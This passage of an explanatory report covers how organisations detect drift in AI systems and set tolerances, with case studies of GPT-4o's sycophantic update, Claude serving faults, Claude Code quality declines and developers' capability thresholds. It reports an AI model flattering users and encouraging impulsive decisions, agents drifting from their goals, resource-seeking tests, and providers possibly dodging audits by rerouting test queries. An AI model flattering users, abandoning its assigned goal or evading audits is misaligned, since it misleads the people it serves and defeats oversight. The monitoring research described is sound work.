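| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms at a steady 0.2% | Time to detect a rise to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or more wrong answers in one week | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Eleven or more in one week | 350 weeks | 23 weeks |
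| Running total reaches 10 | 420 weeks | 10 weeks |

The weekly threshold of eight detects drift fastest, but it produces two or three false alarms a year. Raising it to eleven nearly eliminates them but leads to a five-month delay in detection. The running total produces even fewer false alarms and takes less than half as long to detect drift. A higher h would further reduce false alarms but slow detection.

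The single-week rule is better for sudden, large faults. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares CUSUM and Shewhart charts on standard settings. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, the CUSUM chart takes about 10 samples and the Shewhart chart takes 44. For a rise of three standard deviations, the CUSUM chart takes 2.6 and the Shewhart chart takes 2.0. The chapter notes that people often run both charts at once, and the agency should too.

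CUSUM charts give many more false alarms when successive measurements are correlated. Bourazas gives an example in which moderate correlation cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 samples to 38. A confusing news story about benefits could cause such correlation in the chatbot's measurements by prompting several weeks of unusually difficult questions. The standard solution is to model the correlation first and then chart only the model's prediction errors.

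### Fixed and moving baselines

Even a good chart will miss gradual drift if its baseline moves with the drift. Suppose another of the agency's systems routes incoming letters to teams, and at launch it misdirects 2.0% of them. The error rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points every month. A rule that requires action when the rate is more than 0.5 points above the previous month's would never trigger, but the same tolerance measured from the rate at launch would be exceeded after six months.

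| Month | Error rate | Rise since previous month | Rise since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 4.4% | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The rule based on the previous month never triggers, but the rule with the fixed baseline triggers in month six. Without it, the system would misdirect more than twice as many letters after two years, even though every monthly report would show a change well within the limit.

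A moving baseline is still useful for finding sudden changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly queries to 189 commercial language model services for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it and found 37 suspected changes. This method suits a service whose normal readings vary and whose provider might replace the model overnight. But if the provider changed the model slightly every day, each comparison might look normal.

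An organisation may properly reset a fixed baseline after a deliberate change to the system that staff have tested against the old baseline and approved. For example, if the agency installs a letter-sorting model with an error rate of 1.0%, keeping the old baseline of 2.0% would let the new model's error rate more than double before anyone had to act. A reset is also proper when staff change how they measure errors, provided they have measured a stored set of cases with both the old and new methods, or when the task changes, such as when the system starts to handle handwritten letters.

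In each situation, an identifiable event made the old comparison misleading. Repeated alarms alone don't justify resetting the baseline. Someone other than the system's manager should approve any reset, and the record should keep both the old and new baselines. A reset should not change the ceiling on the error rate, because otherwise five resets that each accept another 0.4 points would let the rate rise by two points.

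Routine retraining needs the same care. Xu's more sensitive test signalled a change in January 2005, at the first yearly retraining after monitoring began, because the link between scores and repayments had become stronger. The test could show that this change was an improvement because it compared an estimate from January alone with one that began the previous August. If the bank had discarded the earlier months at each retraining, a harmful change on the same date would have become part of the new baseline.

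### Telling drift from noise

A score can move a lot when nothing important has changed. Xu estimated that random variation, the number of repayments and the mix of loans could account for about 78% of the monthly variance in a standard accuracy score for the retrained model, without any change in the link. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 57% to 100%.

Language models add noise of their own because they can give different replies to the same question. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a model's internal probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because they depend on which other requests the server is processing at the time. A small fall in a test score may therefore be due to noise.

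Suppose a model scored 90% on a test at launch and its current version scores 87%. If each version answers n different questions, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[(0.87 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n] = √(0.2031 / n).

By convention, researchers use a significance level of 5%, meaning that they wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. They also aim for 80% power, meaning that they detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. To meet both conditions, the real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. With a difference of 0.03,

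n = 0.2031 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,770.

The organisation would need about 1,770 questions per version to reliably distinguish a score of 87% from one of 90%. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many. With only 200 questions per version, it could reliably detect only a fall of about ten points, so it could not reliably tell whether drift had exceeded a two-point tolerance.

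Asking both versions the same questions can considerably reduce the number needed, because the comparison removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. If 4% of questions change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the score still falls by three points, but about 430 questions are enough to detect the fall. The reduction is smaller if the versions disagree more often.

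Frequent testing also makes false alarms likely. A team that tests an unchanged model every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so they fail when someone keeps checking and stops at the first bad result. Sequential tests, like the ones Xu used, allow for repeated checks. Xu set the test for any change in the link so that false alarms would be at least 20 months apart on average. As a result, the test needs stronger evidence at any single check, so it may take longer to detect a real change.

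### Research on language models and agents

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared each model with itself to see how much its safety test scores moved by chance. Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful. One test used 180 questions (30 basic questions, each worded six ways) to check whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required.

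The results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave acceptable replies only 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct answers, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. An organisation that tested the model only with reasoning on could have concluded that nothing had changed, then switched reasoning off to save money and exposed its users to the drift. The baseline record should therefore include the settings used in each test.

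Kaplan's test could detect a change of about three points with reasoning on, but when reasoning was off or the other model was tested, it could detect only changes of about 6.5 to 11 points. A shorter test of 35 harmful requests could miss changes of 10 points or more. Kaplan therefore argues that a finding of "no drift" should state how large a change could have gone unnoticed. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change even though some of the individual scores did, so an organisation needs separate tolerances for different harms. The experiments used small models deliberately trained on bad advice, so the effects of ordinary updates to larger models may differ in size.

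Chauvin and colleagues used a method that is much cheaper than a full safety test. They sent a model a single letter and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words or word fragments in its reply. Even one step of further training can shift these probabilities detectably. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

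The method does not reveal what changed or whether the change is harmful. Two providers declined to give details of the suspected changes, and two others did not reply. A provider could try to cheat by recognising test queries and sending them to the original model, a risk that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also raises. The benefits agency could use such a check to decide when to run its full test, but escalating every time the probabilities moved would be a mistake.

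AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to test because two runs can reach the same result by different routes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on one task with the same model, tools, settings and starting memory. The spread of results shows how much variation is normal, and only a change beyond that spread counts as drift.

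An agent can also drift away from its goal during a single long task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while other messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. The researchers scored drift from 0 (investing entirely in line with the goal) to 1 (entirely against it). Over 30 steps, all the newer models stayed close to 0 and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

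When the newer models took over an account that GPT-4o-mini had already mismanaged, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments. More recent models may do better, but a baseline recorded from a clean start doesn't measure how an agent behaves after inheriting another agent's mistakes. An agent that takes over unfinished work needs a test that includes the previous agent's history.

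How often agents drift in ordinary use is much less certain. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift could cut task success by 42% in multi-agent systems. According to *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), the figure comes from 847 simulated workflows, in which drift typically began after about 73 interactions. An organisation could reasonably use these numbers to decide when to start checking for drift, but not to set a tolerance, because the simulation's assumptions may not match its system.

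### Deriving a tolerance from harm

Statistics can show whether a system has changed, but the tolerance should depend on how much harm the change does. The benefits agency can start by estimating how much claimants would lose at its ceiling of 0.5%, which allows 500 wrong answers a week. Suppose a quarter of the people who get a wrong answer follow it, and they lose £200 each on average. Claimants would then lose £25,000 a week, or £1.3 million a year. If the board decides that this is unacceptable, the agency has to lower the ceiling before it sets a drift tolerance.

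The drift tolerance must be smaller than the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, because a sample can understate the error rate and the rate may keep rising while staff look for the cause. Suppose the fastest drift the agency considers plausible is 0.01 points a week and a repair takes eight weeks. Pooling four weeks of samples gives 8,000 answers, for which a reasonable margin for sampling error is about 0.12 points.

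| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on wrong answers | 0.50 |
| Less the baseline | −0.20 |
| Less further drift during the repair | −0.08 |
| Less the margin for sampling error | −0.12 |
| Drift tolerance | 0.10 |

Someone must therefore act when the rate over four weeks exceeds 0.30%, which means more than 24 wrong answers in 8,000. If the chatbot has not changed, chance alone will cause this in about 2% of four-week periods. If the true rate has reached 0.42%, the highest rate at which an eight-week repair can still keep it below the ceiling, the measured rate will exceed 0.30% about 95% of the time. The agency would keep its weekly threshold for sudden faults.

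Potgieter and colleagues similarly link changes in inputs to outcomes. They replace the customary limits with a maximum amount by which any bin's share may move. In lending, this also limits how far the expected default rate can move, as long as the rate within each bin stays the same. The chatbot's error rates on its four topics add up to 0.80%, so if no topic's share moves by more than five points, the change in the mix can add at most 0.04 points to the overall error rate. The agency could accept that increase without an investigation, whatever the value of the stability index.

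When correct answers are available, an organisation can test for harm directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a sequential test of whether a model's losses exceed a chosen level, however its inputs have changed. Correct answers often arrive late. For example, a lender may wait months to learn who has defaulted. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists methods that allow for this delay.

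The harm-based calculation rests on guesses about how many people follow bad advice and how fast the system might drift, but the agency can check these guesses, for example by calling 100 people who got a wrong answer and asking what they did next. The usual limits of the stability index also rest on a guess about credit portfolios in the 1990s. They are still useful for deciding which of several hundred inputs to look at first, when a separate calculation for each would take too long.

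Sometimes the calculation leaves no room for drift. If the repair took 20 weeks instead of eight, the agency would have to subtract 0.20 points for it, and the drift tolerance would be slightly below zero. The agency would then have to check more answers, prepare a faster repair or lower the baseline error rate before it could rely on monitoring to keep the chatbot under the ceiling. In the earlier example, people writing in a second language got a wrong answer 2.1% of the time, which is already far above a ceiling of 0.5%. The agency needs to fix the chatbot for them or send them to a human adviser before it sets a drift tolerance for this group.

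## Three cases of drift that pre-release checks missed

A drift tolerance protects people only if someone measures the behaviour that changes. In three episodes in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their products worse after their own tests had found little or nothing wrong. Most of the detail comes from the companies' own accounts, which are unusually frank, but each company chose what to disclose.

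### GPT-4o and flattery, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

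A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a combination of changes. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

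Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert staff who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the good results against the staff's vague unease and decided to release the new version.

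The unease may have been more specific than that. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. Four said users in the trial were more likely to come back daily, a measure that mattered to the product team.

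OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours and finished about four days after the full release.

The delay is much longer if counted from the first warning. In March, Sam Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The version OpenAI restored in April had already drifted, since it dated from late March and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

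OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates.

### Claude's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Users can get worse answers even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the servers and software that run its model Claude.

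The first case began on 5 August, when the system started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, which accidentally made the fault worse. In the worst hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

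About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the overall share of misrouted requests understates how badly some users were affected.

On 25 August a configuration error began putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and obvious errors into code. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The same week, engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed an old workaround, which turned out to be hiding a deeper fault. They reversed this change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

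Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor Opus 4.1 responses to a single upgrade, which it had already reversed. That early finding covered only part of the problem, and the routing fault was still growing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished the rollout to its own platforms and Google's on 16 September.

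Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages would have hidden much of the decline anyway. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate by only 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% raises it by 3.2 points. An organisation that sets a tolerance for the average therefore also needs one for the worst-affected users, such as a limit on how many people may have five failures in a row.

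Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the replies people were complaining about. Loosening the rules would have exposed a lot of private material to find a few faults. Anthropic instead promised better tools for investigating the feedback users submit, and more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on its live systems.

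### Claude Code, March and April 2026

About six months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes in the product built around the model.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use | Result of checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
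| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | No fault found |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No decline found |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic's tests detected a small loss of quality at medium effort, and the company accepted it in return for speed. However, it had not set a tolerance for how much quality it would give up. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default.

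The second change should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

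The third change was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Outsiders would have struggled to detect such a small drop. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day. The tracker needs four weeks of results to distinguish a change of 2.3 points from chance, but the instruction was in use for only four days.

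Complaints again came first, and Anthropic began investigating them in early March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by one user, Stella Laurenzo. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing straight away. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one suspected change hid the model's reasoning but did not reduce it.

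In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency. It also says it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with the March change only if the default effort setting doesn't count as part of the model.

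The size of the decline is uncertain. Anthropic's 3% comes from one test of one of the three changes. Nolan cites the chief executive of TrustedSec, a security firm, who said the firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites figures from another firm, Veracode, as a sign of decline, but they hardly support it because Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models.

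After this episode, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and gradually release any changes that might reduce quality.

### Sudden changes that looked gradual

Drift can be sudden as well as slow, so all three episodes qualify, even though each resulted from a change someone made on a particular day rather than from gradual deterioration.

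The Claude episodes looked gradual because the changes reached different people at different times. A programmer who often returned to old sessions might have found Claude Code worse from 4 March, worse again from 26 March, better in early April, and worse on 16 April. A colleague who never left a session idle would have missed the second decline. Their combined complaints would look like a general deterioration with no clear start. GPT-4o fits this description less well because users objected to the April update immediately, although the updates before it had grown gradually more sycophantic.

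A habit in OpenAI's later models comes closer to gradual drift. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company measured the rise and did not find it especially alarming, but by GPT-5.4 the habit was much more noticeable. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures like goblins, and the habit spread to replies without that setting. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other replies. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it picked up the habit too.

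Goblins are mostly harmless, but a tendency to agree with delusions could spread in the same way. Rolling back one release would not remove it, because earlier releases would also contain some of it.

Sudden changes are easier to trace, provided the organisation keeps a dated log of every change to its models, prompts, default settings and servers. Anthropic admits that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in server traffic. In a company that makes hundreds of changes a week, some will coincide by chance with a rise in complaints. Releasing each risky change to a random 5% of users first would give better evidence.

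### Changes that interact

Testing changes separately can miss harm that appears only when they interact. The instruction to keep replies short hurt quality alongside other prompt changes. The 2025 routing fault was minor until the traffic change made it worse. OpenAI did evaluate the combined GPT-4o update as well as its parts, but it had no test for sycophancy, so the extra evaluation could not reveal the problem.

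Ten changes can be combined in 1,013 ways, not counting each change alone, so nobody can test every combination. A company needs to know only about the one it plans to release. It can test all ten changes together, then run ten more tests, each with a different change removed. Those 11 tests would show whether the release is worse than the old version and often which change is responsible. Anthropic used this approach on its prompt in April 2026, but only after users had complained.

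### A threshold for complaints

Neither company describes a number or pattern of complaints that would have obliged anyone to investigate. OpenAI's leaders received the March emails personally and passed them on. Anthropic waited until the reports seemed frequent enough to investigate.

A usable rule would sort complaints by symptom and count them per thousand sessions, so that user growth alone would not trigger it. Thai characters should almost never appear in an English reply, so three reports in a day might be enough to require an investigation. Complaints that a model seems less intelligent arrive every week, so the rule would need a baseline for them and would trigger only when they rose above it by a set amount. The alert should go to an engineer with the authority to reverse recent changes, who should have to record a decision within, say, two working days.

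Complaints are a poor measure of harm, because one angry post can prompt hundreds more and people who enjoy flattery may not complain at all. The rule should therefore trigger an investigation, and the decision on a rollback should wait for its findings.

### How much weight to give a tester's unease

OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers who spend weeks with a model often find something odd about it, and a company that cancelled an update whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. Preferences in a trial also come from real users, whereas a few experts may dislike a new style.

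But the good ratings were weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well in a trial. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' ratings, so the trial measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. The testers' review was the only check in OpenAI's account that picked up any sign of the problem.

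We can apply the break-even rule here with rough numbers. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers express unease about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. They would flag 30 faulty updates and 95 sound ones, so a flagged update has a 24% chance of being faulty. If faulty updates get ratings as good as sound ones, a successful trial does not change that figure.

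Now suppose the benefit of delaying a faulty update for a week of extra tests is ten times the harm of delaying a sound one. The threshold for delay is then 1/11, or about 9%, so the company should delay. Cancelling the update needs stronger evidence, because losing a sound update does more harm than delaying it for a week. If that harm is half the benefit of stopping a faulty update, the threshold is about 33%, and the testers' unease does not justify cancelling.

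The answer depends on how often testers are wrong. If they flagged half of all sound updates, only 6% of flagged updates would be faulty, and the company could reasonably launch on time. It can find out by recording each warning before release and checking later whether it was justified.

A sensible policy would therefore let testers delay a launch but not veto it. They would describe the behaviour that worries them, and someone would have a week to build a test for it. In April 2025, the test might have given the old and new versions several hundred bad business ideas and compared how often each praised them. OpenAI's new policy allows it to block a launch because of qualitative warnings, but doesn't specify how many testers must object or how serious their concern must be. Whoever makes the decision still chooses how much weight to give a warning.

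### Whether the fixes held

Later measurements by OpenAI show less sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test and its successor 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the new model may partly have learned to satisfy the scoring method. In October, OpenAI added more tests, including one for emotional reliance (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*).

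Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at Stanford and MIT also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at handling conversations about mental health, although the Stanford team found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long exchange. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

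Sycophancy persists across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but the researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. However, Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that a Stanford study found a growing tendency to agree with users. Improvement can be uneven within one company. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

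Anthropic's 2025 fixes seem to have helped with the kind of fault that prompted them. When users complained in spring 2026, the company could immediately rule out its servers as the cause. It also reversed a separate Claude Code fault within two days in January 2026, according to Thariq, a member of the team. But the problems users reported that spring came from product settings and prompts, and the new evaluations did not initially reproduce them.

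There is less evidence about the 2026 fixes. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the instructions on brevity still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user also built a workaround that seemed to improve results, but one user's impression is not enough to establish whether the instructions were still doing harm. In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude was writing roughly 90% of the tool's code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete picture of it in mind. The promised tests and gradual releases are therefore more important, because the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning arose where several parts of the system met, and reviewers had missed it.

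## When organisations revise their own thresholds

In the GPT-4o and Claude episodes, the products got worse while the standards for judging them stayed roughly the same. Standards can also change, because an organisation that keeps exceeding a limit may raise it. It may have learned that the limit was too strict, or exceeding it may have come to seem normal.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the second process normalisation of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a ring that gas had eroded. They accepted the risk because they calculated that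 a ring could lose more material and still seal, and because there was a second ring behind it. From then on, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

In 1985, after an O-ring seal burned through, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, but a manager waived it before every later flight. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Each decision differed only slightly from the one before and looked reasonable to those who made it.

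The earlier successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. It would take about 300 launches without a disaster to be reasonably sure that the chance was below 1%.

Unlike drift, which is a change in the system, normalisation of deviance is a change in what people tolerate. Suppose the benefits agency finds 11 wrong answers in a weekly sample, one more than its tolerance, and the head of risk leaves the chatbot running because nobody has complained. A month later there are 12, and the head of risk accepts this too because it seems close enough to 11. The written tolerance is still ten, but the agency now accepts 12. A better control chart would not help, because the head of risk already knows the count is over the limit.

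### Capability thresholds at three developers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with such thresholds. The Google DeepMind row describes the September 2025 version of its policy.

| Developer | What triggers a review | Who decides | What must follow |
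|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons, or greatly speeding up AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned protections and a published risk report, with no automatic halt |
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" level of ability in an area such as cybersecurity | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
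| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", with an earlier alert level | A corporate governance body | A response plan, and an approved safety case before release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows leaders to reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's board usually receives a risk report only after the two executives have approved it. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, receive the report with any internal criticism.

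Anthropic's threshold for automated research has had the most thorough test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. One is for its models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
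- The automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81, not 18. Doubling the rate also takes much more than doubling researchers' output, because progress depends on computing power too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that researchers would need to work ten times as fast.

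### How the promises changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each threshold to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

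The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses the research threshold. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve.

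OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

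Whether such clauses are reasonable depends on whether the developers' risks overlap. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a second developer relaxes its safeguards until its own model creates a 1.9% chance. If the danger is that a terrorist will use whichever model is easiest to misuse, the second model may add little, because the terrorist already has the first. If the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, the two risks add up to about 3.9%. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. None of the three developers' clauses, as described here, makes this distinction.

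*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken mostly from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The policies did poorly on the elements that an escalation procedure needs. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal audit. The median for risk governance overall was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found in the group would have scored 75%.

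These scores measure written promises, so a company with a vague policy may still act well. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. The assessment found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry.

### A threshold met by forecast

In early 2026 Anthropic was already finding it hard to show that its models were below its research thresholds. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two thresholds then in force, but that ruling out that it had required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Most of the relevant tests had become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 of its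 own staff.

The rewritten policy came into force two weeks later. Anthropic clarified its definition of the research threshold in April and changed it again in July. The July version excludes cases in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is constant or slowing because of other factors. Anthropic said it made the change because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

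In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

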